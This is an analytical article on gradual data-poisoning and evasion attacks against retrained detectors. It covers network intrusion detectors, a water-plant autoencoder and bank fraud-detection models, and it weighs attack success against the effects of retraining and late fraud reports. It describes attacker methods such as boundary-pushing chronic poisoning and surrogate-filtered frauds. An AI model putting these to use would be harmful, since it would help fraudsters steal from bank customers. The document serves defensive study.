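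The proof for non-shifted attacks uses the fact that averaging over T batches reduces the variance of random noise by a factor of T at most. An adversary whose noise variance grows in proportion to T therefore cancels the benefit. This matters little for payments, where a perturbation that grows without limit would soon cross the blocking threshold.

A gradual fraudster, whose changes are frequent, small and always in the same direction, fits the first row of the table. Convergence isn't provable in that case, but in the example the error settles at Δ. If the adversary poisoned only one batch in ten and the model weighted all batches equally, the average error would settle at a tenth of Δ. The theorem also applies to a defender whose only tool is the penalty H. A bank can hold data back, investigate a sample of payments or compare the model with an older copy, none of which the proof covers.

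Hu and Duan propose a way to find poisoned batches when attacks are infrequent. A sudden jump in the parameters may come from a malicious batch or from an honest batch that corrects earlier damage. Their score combines two consecutive updates to cancel the influence of everything before them. When the score is too high, the system discards both updates and restores the model that preceded them, even though one of the two batches may have been honest.

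They prove a guarantee for this method in linear regression, where the adversary alters only the labels. With K poisoned batches out of T, the remaining error is at most proportional to K²/T, so doubling the number of poisoned batches quadruples the bound and doubling the total number of batches halves it. A bank that retrains monthly gets only 120 batches in ten years, so a guarantee about very large T is of little use to it. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who takes small steps at every update, because it applies to infrequent poisoning.

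In the remaining case, the adversary adds frequent, bounded noise that averages to zero. Its best plan is to concentrate the noise on the features to which the model is most sensitive, and the defender responds with a heavier penalty in those directions. In a simplified stationary case, the error then falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. The heavier penalty improves most on a standard one when a single highly sensitive direction would otherwise account for most of the error.

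Hu and Duan tested the methods on two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 batches. When they poisoned 10 random batches with shifted perturbations, their check found every attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. Without the check, accuracy on CIFAR-100 looked deceptively stable during the attack, so someone watching only accuracy could have missed it. But 10 poisoned batches in 100 could equally be the start of a frequent attack, because the theory separates the two types by what happens as T grows, which nobody can observe in a run of 100 updates.

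iCaRL, a method that mixes stored clean examples into each update, did better than a standard penalty method against the ten shifted attacks but considerably worse against frequent, non-shifted noise. The old examples helped the model resist a push in one direction but didn't make it less sensitive to carefully aimed noise.

### Fifteen rounds against intrusion detectors

Some of the most striking experimental results come from network security. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) credits the boiling-frog attack to Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, whose 2009 study of network traffic also proposed a defence called ANTIDOTE. The attack targeted detectors based on principal component analysis, a method that summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. These detectors treat variation outside those directions as suspicious. An attacker who slowly adds traffic that varies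 in a chosen direction can make that direction part of the summary.

Li and colleagues objected that such attacks assume full knowledge of the target and work poorly on other kinds of model. They wanted an attack that would work on many kinds. Their attacker knows the training data and can observe how the model classifies an input, but doesn't know what type of model it is. The attacker can't change existing records, but adds new ones before each retraining. These lie close to the model's boundary between normal and malicious traffic, on the normal side. Each retraining moves the boundary a little further into the malicious side, and the attacker repeats the process from the new boundary. The researchers call this chronic poisoning.

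They attacked six models on three public collections of network records: KDDCUP99, a revised version of it called NSL-KDD, and Kyoto 2006+, which comes from servers at Kyoto University. The first two experiments used 6,472 training records each. They set the poisoning ratio at 7%, ran 15 rounds and repeated each experiment ten times. On the KDDCUP99 evaluation data, the accuracy of four of the models fell as follows:

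| Model | Before the attack | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 92.6% | 61.0% | 42.9% | 36.8% |
| Logistic regression | 97.9% | 93.1% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 92.9% | 85.2% | 78.6% | 39.9% |
| Support vector machine, radial | 98.1% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 74.6% |

A model that accepted every record in this test would be 29% accurate, since 2,000 of the 6,820 records were normal. The two worst models finished close to that. On the Kyoto data, all six models fell from above 93% accuracy to between 41% and 57%.

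In the published procedure, a 7% ratio can let an attacker gradually take over the training set, because the poisoned records from each round stay, no new honest traffic arrives and nothing expires. On the narrowest reading, the 7% refers only to the 2,000 normal training records. An attacker who uses the whole allowance then adds 2,100 poisoned records over 15 rounds, which is more than half of the supposedly normal examples. Other readings give a larger share. The experiment is therefore much less informative about an attacker whose share stays at 7% because honest data keep arriving. Under Kloft and Laskov's formula, a constant 7% share would move a centre by only 0.075 radii.

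### The water-plant experiments

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that some detectors strongly resist gradual poisoning. They attacked an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error raises an alert. Engineers use such detectors to spot tampering in industrial plants and retrain them as equipment and conditions change.

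The data came from a small-scale water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, where 51 sensors, pumps and valves reported their state every second. The researchers used ten recorded attacks in which someone had falsified a sensor reading. In some, a falsely low water-level reading causes the plant to keep filling a tank until it overflows. The attacker aimed to retrain the detector, step by step, to accept the false readings.

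The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector and its retraining schedule but faced two restrictions. Only data that raised no alert could enter the next training set, and the poisoned detector still could not raise false alarms on normal readings. The training data were ten times as long as the attack to be hidden, and the detector retrained after every poisoned sequence.

Tests on artificial wave signals had already ruled out large changes. In one test, on signals ranging from −1 to 1, the simpler of the researchers' two methods could hide a distortion of at most 0.4, and this took more poisoned data than the original training data. The researchers therefore scaled down the plant attacks, and four of the ten then succeeded, at between about a third and 70% of their original size. Three of these four failed once the detector also monitored two more related sensors. The fourth had needed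 no poisoning, because its error was already below the alert threshold, and it failed when the researchers halved the threshold.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, a later study by the same researchers and Battista Biggio, reached a much less reassuring result with the same plant and type of detector. It covered seven attacks on water-level sensors. A simple method that moved the false readings towards the target in steps hid all seven when the detector examined readings in sequences of two, and six when it used sequences of 10, 20 or 30. A more sophisticated method hid between four and six, depending on the sequence length.

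The earlier finding of resistance therefore depended on the details of the test. Many of the original attacks used values far outside anything in the training data. One flow reading was outside the normal range by more than 20 times the range's width. The later study left out the flow and pressure attacks. Its researchers lacked the true readings behind the recorded attacks, so they recreated each one by altering normal data by no more than the width of the normal range. They also changed the detector's output layer and training. Because so much changed at once, comparing the two studies can't reveal which change mattered most, but a target closer to normal behaviour is an obvious candidate.

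On artificial signals, many successful attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set. The researchers found that with unlimited time they could hide almost any change that the detector's output layer could represent. But they capped the attack at 300 rounds, because in a real plant ordinary drift would undo the poisoning or an operator would notice it.

Simple changes to the detector made attacks even harder. With sequences of 30 readings instead of two, hiding one of the attacks took 32 poisoned samples instead of one. A lower alert threshold also blocked many attacks, and the researchers could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the plant data. Running two detectors side by side helped even more. To hide a change of 0.5 in an artificial signal, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples against a detector with sequences of two readings,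 five against one with sequences of 22, and 62 against both together.

### Why the results differ

Excluding flagged data can't explain why these detectors differ. Kloft and Laskov's detector ignored points it rejected, the plant detectors learned only from readings that raised no alert, and Li and colleagues built their poisoned records so that the current model would accept them. Exclusion forces the attacker to take small steps, but it doesn't limit the number of steps.

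The balance between honest and malicious data limits how far an attacker can move a model. In Kloft and Laskov's formula, honest points keep pulling the centre back, and the attack stalls when their pull equals that of the malicious points. The intrusion detectors received no fresh honest data, so no opposing pull grew as the boundary moved.

The attacks also had different goals. Li and colleagues wanted to make the detector worse in general, so any malicious record that slipped through counted as a success. Kravchik and Shabtai needed one particular false reading to pass while every normal reading still passed. Having to avoid false alarms makes it much harder for an attacker to change a model by a large amount, because the parameters that let the false reading pass also affect how the model reconstructs normal ones. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the small number of parameters in their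 networks contributed to this difficulty.

In a water plant, physics also constrains the attacker. Water flowing into a tank raises its level, so a falsified level reading won't match the reading from a flow meter that hasn't been tampered with. This is probably why two extra sensors were enough to defeat three attacks. An attacker who controlled all the related sensors could make their readings match, but neither plant study tested that.

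The effect of model type was less consistent. On KDDCUP99, logistic regression lost 17 percentage points of accuracy and naive Bayes lost 56. On the Kyoto data, logistic regression lost more than naive Bayes, 44 points compared with 38, so a bank couldn't rely on either ranking when choosing a model.

The network records were old benchmarks even in 2018, and the plant autoencoders were deliberately simple, so the percentages are weak evidence about systems in use in 2026. But the argument about shares doesn't depend on the age of the model. Hu and Duan's one-parameter proof has much the same structure as Kloft and Laskov's calculation. In both, repeated pushes in one direction leave a lasting error whose size depends on how hard and how often the attacker pushes.

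### What carries over to payments

Suppose a bank's training window contains a million payments, including 300 accepted frauds that nobody reported. Under Kloft and Laskov's limit, those frauds could move the model by at most about one and a half cents if it behaved like a single centre with a margin of €50.

The limit on how far an attacker can move the model depends on the attacker's share of the payments that the model groups together. A newly launched payment service may be vulnerable because it has few honest customers in its first weeks, so a small gang could supply much of the early data. As honest use grew, the gang's share would fall and so would the limit, provided that the bank discarded the early payments or outweighed them with later ones. An established service has more protection, partly because developers usually set a minimum size for the groups that a decision tree can create.

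A longer training window delays the attack but doesn't reduce how far it can eventually move the model, so it helps only when the fraudster can't keep up the share of contaminated payments for long enough. A longer window also takes longer to clear afterwards, because contaminated payments stay in it until they expire.

Fraud reports give banks labelled examples of fraud, which the centroid detector and the autoencoders never had because they learn only what is normal. Firms often give fraudulent examples extra weight in training, which increases the effect of each report. The intrusion detectors also had labelled attacks in their training data, including more than 4,000 in the KDDCUP99 experiment, and their accuracy still collapsed. However, they never received new labelled attacks, whereas a bank normally keeps receiving fraud reports as long as some victims complain.

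Physics constrains a water plant more tightly than anything constrains payments. A customer who has never spent more than €200 can legitimately buy a €3,000 sofa, so a bank can't treat every unusual payment as tampering. The nearest equivalent to adding sensors is adding information the fraudster doesn't control. If money from ten unrelated victims arrives in the same account, that account's history can expose the fraud even when each victim's payments look ordinary.

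A fraudster also has different incentives from a saboteur at a water plant. The saboteur gains nothing until the final attack, so a defence that raises the number of poisoned samples needed from eight to 62 may make the plan impractical. The fraudster profits from every step, so slowing the attack limits the losses but doesn't make the early steps unprofitable.

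## What happened when researchers attacked bank models that retrain?

The most direct test of gradual poisoning against a bank is a set of simulations by Paladini and colleagues from the Politecnico di Milano. They attacked six fraud-detection models using data from an Italian bank, and retrained the models as the attack went on. The attacker stole money in every setting, and in the worst case took more than €1 million from thirty customers in two months. The researchers didn't report a comparison with a model that wasn't retrained, so it is unclear how much of the theft depended on retraining.

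### The simulated bank and its attacker

The simulated bank's data cover 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The legitimate transfers are real, and experts inspected them by hand. Only 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds are real. Because the bank's records contained too few frauds, the researchers generated the rest with a procedure that banking experts validated.

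Two of the six models, logistic regression and a support vector machine, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees. The other two are a small neural network and an "active learning" system that pairs the random forest with an autoencoder. Each model first trained on about 306,000 transfers, then retrained weekly or every two weeks for two months. Retraining included all the old data, but a transfer's weight halved about every four months.

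These models were unusually strict. They caught 90% to 94% of ordinary fraud but also flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of legitimate transfers, compared with 0.1% at Stripe. As Paladini and colleagues point out, a stricter model makes the attacker's job harder, so a bank that tolerates fewer false alarms might lose more than the simulated one did.

In each run the attacker controlled the accounts of thirty randomly chosen customers and began a new round of frauds after each retraining. The attacker designed the frauds to resemble each victim's habits and submitted only those that a surrogate model accepted.

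The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the bank's model. The grey-box attacker knew which features the model used and how often the bank retrained it, but not what type of model it was or what data it was trained on. The black-box attacker knew none of this. The grey-box and black-box attackers, who had no copy of the model, trained a surrogate model on transfers that the same bank had processed in 2012 and 2013. The researchers also varied the attacker's patience, using greedy, medium and conservative plans, and averaged three runs of each combination.

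### How much the attacker stole

With limited knowledge (black-box or grey-box), the attacker stole between €41,995 and €388,342 in total, depending on the model and the plan. With full knowledge the range was €213,026 to €1,029,231. The largest loss comes to about €34,000 per victim. These are the averages over the three plans when the bank retrained every two weeks:

| Model | Legitimate transfers flagged | Black-box loss | Grey-box loss | White-box loss | Victims protected (black-box) |
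|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 | €251,000 | €920,000 | 61% |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €276,000 | €502,000 | 59% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €316,000 | €673,000 | 63% |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €158,000 | €424,000 | 71% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €81,000 | €294,000 | 89% |
| Active learning | 9.4% | €53,000 | €57,000 | €274,000 | 85% |

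A "protected" victim is one whose account the bank eventually put on hold. Across all the limited-knowledge settings, the bank did this for 53% to 91% of victims. Some had presumably lost money by then, since the median time to detection ranged from about 3 to 16 days. The bank never caught the white-box attacker, because an attacker who can test every payment on an exact copy of the model never has to submit one that it would flag.

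The grey-box attacker knew the features and the retraining schedule, but this didn't help consistently. It stole more than the black-box attacker from four of the models and less from the other two. One reason may be that the black-box attacker assumed the bank retrained every two weeks, which happened to be right in these results.

Paladini and colleagues suggest that shallower models (logistic regression, the neural network and the support vector machine) are more vulnerable, but differences in false alarms may be a simpler explanation. In the table, models with fewer false alarms lost more in the black-box attacks, without exception. The random forest and the active learning system may have lost least mainly because they flagged so many transfers, legitimate or not. In the two months of the test, the active learning system would have flagged about 16,000 legitimate transfers, compared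 with about 7,400 for the support vector machine. Six models are too few to confirm this explanation, but a bank choosing between model types would need to compare them at the same false positive rate.

The greedy plan stole more than the conservative one in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and attacker's knowledge. The exception was the neural network under a white-box attack. This fits poorly with the boiling-frog idea, though a conservative attacker might overtake a greedy one in a simulation longer than this one, which covered two months and about four retrainings.

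### A second simulation with much larger losses

A master's thesis from the same university, Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, reports thefts many times larger. Ventura set out to improve on an earlier thesis by Monti, whose grey-box attacker took at most €551,236 from thirty victims. Ventura's attacker had only fifteen victims, but could control more details of each payment and used a better surrogate model. The eight target models were trained on Italian transfers from the same periods as those in the Paladini study.

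When the bank retrained weekly, the white-box attacker following the conservative plan stole between €5.6 million and €11.3 million from the eleven victims who mostly paid Italian recipients. (The paper's text gives €10.55 million as the maximum, but its table has a higher figure for logistic regression.) The four victims who mostly paid recipients abroad lost at most about €519,000 in total. In the grey-box setting, the same eleven victims lost between €1.0 million and €2.3 million.

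The greedy version of the white-box attack reached €45.5 million, or more than €4 million per victim across eleven victims. Few customers have that much to steal. Reaching the full total would take more than 900 payments in eight weeks, even at €50,000 each, the largest transfer in the data. Paladini and colleagues don't list account balances among the attributes of their transfers, and without balances a simulation can't stop the attacker when an account is empty. Ventura's larger totals are therefore better evidence of what the models would accept than of what a bank could lose.

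The choice of victims also raised the totals. Ventura used only customers who had made at least four transfers in the month before the attack, and spread them over nine spending categories. Customers who make many large transfers are rare at the bank, so this selection gave them much more weight than a random draw would have.

Ventura's thesis reverses part of the Paladini study's ranking of models. The support vector machine lost the most on average in the Paladini study's white-box attacks, but the least among Ventura's domestic victims. It also flagged the smallest share of legitimate transfers of any model in the Paladini study and the largest, 17.7%, in Ventura's. This fits the idea that a model's strictness matters more than its type, although Ventura's other seven models fit it less well.

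Ventura's active learning system, which combined different components from those in the Paladini study, missed only 12 of 2,323 ordinary frauds in testing. It then lost €10.6 million to the white-box attacker, the second-highest loss of the eight. Ordinary frauds come from criminals who don't know the model's weak spots, so testing on them is a poor guide to how the model will handle an attacker who can practise on a copy of it.

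### How much of the loss depended on retraining?

In the Paladini study's limited-knowledge attacks, the sum stolen grew by 21% to 128% a week on average. The researchers interpret this growth as a sign that the poisoned model was adapting to the attacker's behaviour. But the attacker also planned more and larger frauds in every round, so the thefts would have grown even against a model that never retrained and accepted every transaction.

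The growth rates give a rough upper limit on the effect of retraining, because money stolen before the first retraining can't have depended on it. If the amount stolen grows by 21% a week for eight weeks, the first two weeks account for about 13% of the total. At 80% a week, they account for 2%. Retraining could therefore have contributed to most of the loss, but the growth rates are also consistent with it contributing nothing.

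Changes in the victims' profiles could explain some of the growth. All six models shared a core of 20 features, 17 of which come from the customer's past transfers. Twelve of these describe earlier payments to the same recipient, and they may have changed little because the simulated attacker assigned recipient accounts at random. The other five cover the customer's overall recent spending or past payments to the same country, and accepted frauds would change these directly. Those changes may not help the attacker, because a sudden rise in weekly spending can make the next payment look riskier.

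The researchers also had the attacker update the surrogate during the attack, so the surrogate may have let larger frauds through for reasons unrelated to the bank's model.

Research on evasion shows that an attacker can succeed without poisoning the model. Carminati, Santini and colleagues published *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* in 2020. According to Paladini and colleagues, the attacker in that paper studies the victims' habits, builds a surrogate for the bank's model and submits only the frauds that the surrogate classifies as legitimate. The attacker in the poisoning study repeats much the same procedure after every retraining. In 2025 Lunghi and several co-authors published *FRAUD-RLA*, an evasion attack on card-fraud models that uses reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Such an attacker could steal more each week even if the model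 never changed.

### Comparing retraining schedules

The Milan studies' nearest thing to a control is their comparison of retraining every week with retraining every two weeks. Over two months, a model is retrained about eight times on the weekly schedule and about four times on the other. If poisoned retraining drove the losses, one might expect more retrainings to increase them.

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between the retraining schedules, with one exception. Against the neural network, the white-box attacker took €728,843 to €913,697 when the bank retrained weekly, compared with €461,355 to €555,422 when it retrained every two weeks. This difference may be a real effect of poisoning, but it may also be partly chance. Elsewhere in the study, adding a filter changed average losses by as much as 46% with no consistent benefit, and the researchers attribute such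 swings to which victims the attacker happened to draw.

In Ventura's white-box results, the conservative attacker took between 3.8 and 5.7 times as much from domestic victims when the bank retrained weekly. Ventura attributes this to faster poisoning. But the attacker launched a new round after each retraining, so weekly retraining also doubled the number of rounds, which may explain part of the increase.

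If the amount stolen grows by half each round, whatever the model learns, eight rounds bring in about six times as much as four rounds that start from the same sum. The ratio falls to about three if the first two-week round brings in twice as much as the first one-week round. More frequent attacks could therefore produce a difference of the observed size without any poisoning.

Ventura's black-box attacks happen to separate the attacker's schedule from the bank's, because there the attacker assumed weekly retraining whatever the bank did:

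| Model | Loss with weekly retraining | Loss with two-weekly retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €1,658,038 | €1,530,935 | 1.08 |
| XGBoost | €1,022,444 | €1,212,172 | 0.84 |
| LightGBM | €849,368 | €733,666 | 1.16 |
| CatBoost | €1,428,393 | €1,497,813 | 0.95 |
| Support vector machine | €491,297 | €505,888 | 0.97 |
| Neural network | €1,005,478 | €1,170,102 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression | €1,592,290 | €1,658,829 | 0.96 |
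| Active learning | €1,526,330 | €1,530,502 | 1.00 |

These are domestic victims' losses to the conservative plan. In a variant of the attack that focused on payment size, the ratios ranged from 0.89 to 1.17. If the attacker's timing stays the same, halving the number of retrainings makes almost no difference.

This suggests that how often a bank retrains matters little, but it doesn't show that retraining itself is unimportant, because both simulated banks retrained at least four times. If the first retraining causes most of the damage, as it did in the toy detector when the attacker's share was small, both schedules would lead to similar losses.

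### An experiment that would separate the effects

A simulation could measure the effect of retraining directly by extending the comparison between frozen and retrained copies. Researchers would run one attack against a bank that retrains normally and record every payment the attacker submits. They would then present the same payments, in the same order, to four copies of the model:

| Copy | What it learns during the attack |
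|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing |
| Clean | New payments from honest customers only |
| Poisoned | The same honest payments, plus accepted frauds labelled as legitimate |
| Corrected | The same honest payments, plus accepted frauds labelled as fraud |

The clean copy is needed because retraining changes a model even when nobody attacks it. If honest customers spend more in December, a retrained model may accept larger payments than a frozen one, and anyone comparing only those two would wrongly attribute the change to the attacker. Comparing the poisoned copy with the clean one shows the effect of the mislabelled frauds, and comparing the poisoned copy with the corrected one shows how much the bank loses by not having the right labels.

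Each copy would score every payment twice, once with the victim's real history and once with the attacker's earlier frauds removed from it. If all four copies flag a €900 fraud when the earlier frauds are removed but accept it when they are included, the victim's profile explains the acceptance. If only the poisoned copy accepts the payment, whichever history it uses, poisoning explains the acceptance.

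Replaying recorded payments shows which decisions change, but not how much money the attacker would steal, because an attacker whose payment fails would then act differently. To measure that amount, the researchers would have to rerun the whole attack against each copy of the model, with the same victims and the same random choices. They would also need many more than three runs. If the random selection of victims alone can change average losses by 46%, a small study could easily miss a poisoning effect of 10% or 20%.

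### Can thirty victims poison a bank's model?

Lunghi and colleagues object that a production system handles too many transactions for fraudsters to inject enough to affect training. The Paladini study reports a poisoning rate (the number of accepted frauds divided by all transactions), which can be used to test this objection.

The table's unit is ambiguous because the heading gives the rate in units of 10⁻⁴ and the entries also carry a percent sign, as in "135.20%". If this means 135.20 ten-thousandths of a percent, the entry corresponds to about 64 frauds. On this reading, the entries are whole numbers of payments or thirds of one, as they should be for an average of three runs. The sums are also plausible, at about €480 to €3,400 per accepted fraud in the attacks with the smallest and largest limited-knowledge losses. Ignoring the percent sign would give a hundred times as many frauds,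 some of which would average only a few euros each.

The limited-knowledge attacks therefore added about 55 to 114 frauds to some 476,000 transfers, or at most 0.024%. Even the white-box attacks added only about 99 to 203. In the toy detector with a €50 margin, 114 frauds among 476,000 transfers would move the centre by about one cent.

A decision tree can put frauds in a small group, where each one has more influence on the group's prediction, but the trees in this study were shallow. Each tree in the XGBoost model sorted transfers into at most four groups, averaging more than 75,000 transfers each. Each tree in the random forest had at most 32 groups, averaging more than 9,000.

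The groups that matter for catching fraud are smaller than average. If one held 5,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, adding all 114 frauds with the wrong label would lower its recorded fraud rate from 20% to 19.6%, which would rarely change a decision. The neural network could respond to narrower patterns, which may be why it was the only model that seemed to lose more under weekly retraining.

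The attacker's share of the victims' own histories is much larger. The average customer made about eight transfers in the four months of data, so thirty average customers made about 244. Adding between 55 and 114 frauds gives the attacker between 18% and 32% of their combined history. Counting only the two months of the attack, the share would be between 39% and 57%. If the victims made four transfers a month, Ventura's minimum, the four-month share would be between 10% and 19%. These shares are estimates because the researchers don't report how many transfers the victims made.

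In the toy detector, a ratio of 114 frauds to 244 honest transfers moves the centre by about €23, roughly 2,000 times as far as in the bank's whole training set. Lunghi and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing about the shared model in this simulation, but the victims still have little protection. A thief can distort the records of thirty customers without noticeably affecting the other 58,000.

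A larger gang would have more influence on the model. With 3,000 victims and the same success per victim, it would add up to 11,400 frauds to the training data, or about 2.3% of the total. But it would have to control one in twenty of the bank's customers and would steal nearly €39 million. A bank would probably notice losses that large before anyone examined its model. At a payment firm with 100 million transactions in the same period, 11,400 frauds would be about 0.01% of the data.

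### Silent victims and a well-informed attacker

The assumption that victims never report a theft matters most for the largest losses. A customer might overlook one unfamiliar payment of €50, but is much less likely to miss the loss of several thousand euros over two months. Because the thefts grow over time, a single early report could stop the theft from that account before the largest rounds. The published totals are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast, even when the attacker knows nothing about the model.

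The black-box attacker also knows more than the name suggests. The surrogate was trained on more than half a million transfers by the same bank's customers, and Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the attack with attacker data from a different population. A real gang would also have to find its own examples of fraud, whereas the researchers used the same procedure to add synthetic frauds to both the attacker's data and the bank's, so the surrogate and the target probably learned similar fraud patterns.

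Even with this help, the surrogate was an imperfect guide. It rejected about nine in ten of the frauds the attacker generated, and the bank's models accepted only 49% to 83% of the frauds the surrogate approved.

Biarese's thesis suggests that an attacker with a worse surrogate would steal much less. He simulated attacks on five models that retrained every two weeks, and compared methods that use only the surrogate's answers with methods that use its gradients, which show how a small change in each input would alter the score. The gradient-based attacks stole far less unless the attacker had full knowledge of the bank's system. Biarese attributes this to their less precise surrogate. However, the frauds they did submit were more likely to get past the bank's model.

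## Do late fraud reports undo the contamination?

In the Milan simulations, victims never report a theft. Many real customers do, and each report lets the bank change a payment's label from "legitimate" to "fraud". If the bank then trains a new model on the corrected records, the payment serves as an example of fraud.

A system that adjusts its model slightly with each new observation doesn't automatically benefit from late fraud reports, because correcting an old record doesn't change the model's parameters. Even with periodic retraining, a report that arrives after the training date has no effect until the next retraining. How far late reports undo the contamination therefore depends mostly on how many victims report and how long they take.

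### How labels arrive

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how payments are labelled at a company that handles European card payments. Some labels arrive quickly, after the model picks out the riskiest payments and investigators phone the cardholders to check whether each one was genuine. The researchers call these labels feedback. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that this check takes from a few minutes to several days, depending on how risky the alert looks.

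When investigators confirm a fraud, they block the card and usually check its other recent payments, so one alert can lead them to correct several older labels. This is a problem for a gradual attacker, whose later frauds are larger and more conspicuous. In the simulations by Paladini and colleagues, a bank that reviewed the accounts it had put on hold could have relabelled the earlier thefts as fraud.

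Most labels arrive much later, because customers read their statements at different intervals and dispute paperwork adds more delay. Card networks normally allow 120 days for a chargeback, and up to 540 days in some cases, according to Stripe's *Chargeback time limits in the UK*. The company in the 2017 study waits a set number of days before adding undisputed payments to the training data as genuine.

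*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for a correct label the "blind period". It also notes that regulated firms put new software through quality checks and manual validation, so a corrected model may not be in use until well after the corrected labels arrive.

Han and colleagues measured the delay at Ant International. They took payments made in April and May 2026 and counted the fraud reports and fraud chargebacks that had arrived by 26 October. An exponential distribution, in which the chance of a report arriving on any given day stays constant until it arrives, fits their figures well if the mean delay is 30 days:

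| Days since the payment | Labels received at Ant International | Exponential delay, mean 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% | 63.2% |
| 60 | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| 90 | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| 120 | 98.3% | 98.2% |

These are percentages of the labels that had arrived by October, so they exclude frauds that were never reported and any that were reported later. Labels for the last payments in the sample had only 148 days to arrive, so the true delays are probably a little longer.

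Reports about instant bank transfers may come faster. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's Pix payment system, bases its reporting delays on central bank statistics. It assumes that 35% of reports come from a fast group with a median delay of 20 minutes, and the rest from a slow group with a median of five days. A bank that handles both cards and instant transfers would then have quite different reporting delays within one training set.

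### Learning from alerts and late labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues wanted to know how a model should use the two kinds of label. Their data covered more than 75 million online card payments over three years, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. They then retrained random forests daily on different data and measured how many of the 100 checked cards turned out to be fraudulent:

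| Training data | 2013 data | 2014–2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 21% | 25% |
| Feedback and late labels pooled | 22% | 25% |
| Feedback only | 32% | 32% |
| Separate models for each, scores averaged | 35% | 37% |
| All labels, with no delay | 25% | 30% |

Pooling the late labels with the feedback achieved almost nothing because the late labels vastly outnumber the feedback. Training a separate model on each and averaging their scores gives the feedback half the influence. This identified fraudulent cards better than an unrealistic model that received every label immediately, although that model was better at ranking payments as a whole.

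When the researchers lengthened the delay to 15 days, retraining on late labels alone brought little benefit. On the 2014–2015 data, a model retrained this way found fraud on 24% of the checked cards, compared with 23% for a model that was never retrained. The gap was larger on the 2013 data, at 24% against 20%.

Keeping the models separate might also limit poisoning. A fraud that raises no alert and produces no complaint enters only the late-label model's training data, so half of the final score comes from a model that it hasn't contaminated. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues didn't test an attack, and the feedback model may score such payments poorly because its training data include few of them. In their test data, as in a bank's own records, unreported frauds also count as genuine payments.

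### The model chooses its own labels

The 2014–2015 data contain more than 54 million payments over ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day. With 100 cards to check, investigators see only a tiny fraction of these payments, which the model selects. This problem is called selective labels: a system's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. If the model underrates one kind of fraud, those payments raise no alerts and investigators supply no examples of it. Only outside complaints can then correct the error, and without them the next model is likely to underrate that fraud too.

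Statisticians often correct for a selective sample by giving more weight to the kinds of example that were unlikely to be selected. Write s = 1 if investigators checked a payment, x for its features and y for its class. The weight is then

w = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this correction on the feedback model, and it made the model worse. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell from 32% to 26% on the 2014–2015 data and from 32% to 25% on the 2013 data. They think this happened because the payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be checked, so the weights reduce the influence of the most useful examples. The correction worked when they selected payments at random from those above €500.

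A gradual attacker is harder for this method to handle. If the model never flags a certain kind of payment, investigators will almost never check it, and weighting can't make up for the missing examples.

Investigators could check a random sample of payments that seem harmless to find out whether any are fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, concluded that companies wouldn't accept this because staff would have to check many uninteresting payments. With a fixed number of investigators, each random check also leaves a risky payment unchecked. These drawbacks matter less if the firm has reason to fear contamination.

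Missing labels distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a fraud detector on an online platform that flagged accounts absent from the list of known fraudsters. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts in one group and recorded many of the bans under later fraud cases. Scoring the detector against the original list would have counted those correct alerts as mistakes.

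### How many accepted frauds are still mislabelled?

A simple formula shows how much of the contamination late reports could remove. Suppose that a bank accepts frauds at a steady rate over a training window of W days and retrains at the end of it. A share q of the frauds will eventually lead to a report, after an exponential delay with mean L. By the time a fraud is a days old, the probability that somebody has reported it is q(1 − exp(−a/L)). The probability that it still has the label "legitimate" is therefore

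1 − q + q · exp(−a/L)

Because the frauds are spread evenly, every age from 0 to W is equally common. Averaging over those ages gives the mislabelled share M of all accepted frauds in the window:

M = (1 − q) + q · (L/W) · (1 − exp(−W/L))

The term 1 − q covers frauds that nobody will ever report, and the rest covers reports still on their way. With L at 30 days, close to the Ant International figures, the shares are:

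| Share eventually reported (q) | 30-day window | 90-day window | 180-day window | 365-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 32% | 17% | 8% |
| 80% | 71% | 45% | 33% | 27% |
| 50% | 82% | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| 10% | 96% | 93% | 92% | 91% |

Nobody knows q for a typical bank, and 80% is only an example. The formula also assumes that a bank trains on payments up to the retraining date, corrects a label as soon as a report arrives, and treats every unreported payment as legitimate. A holding period, which keeps the newest payments out of training, would lower the shares.

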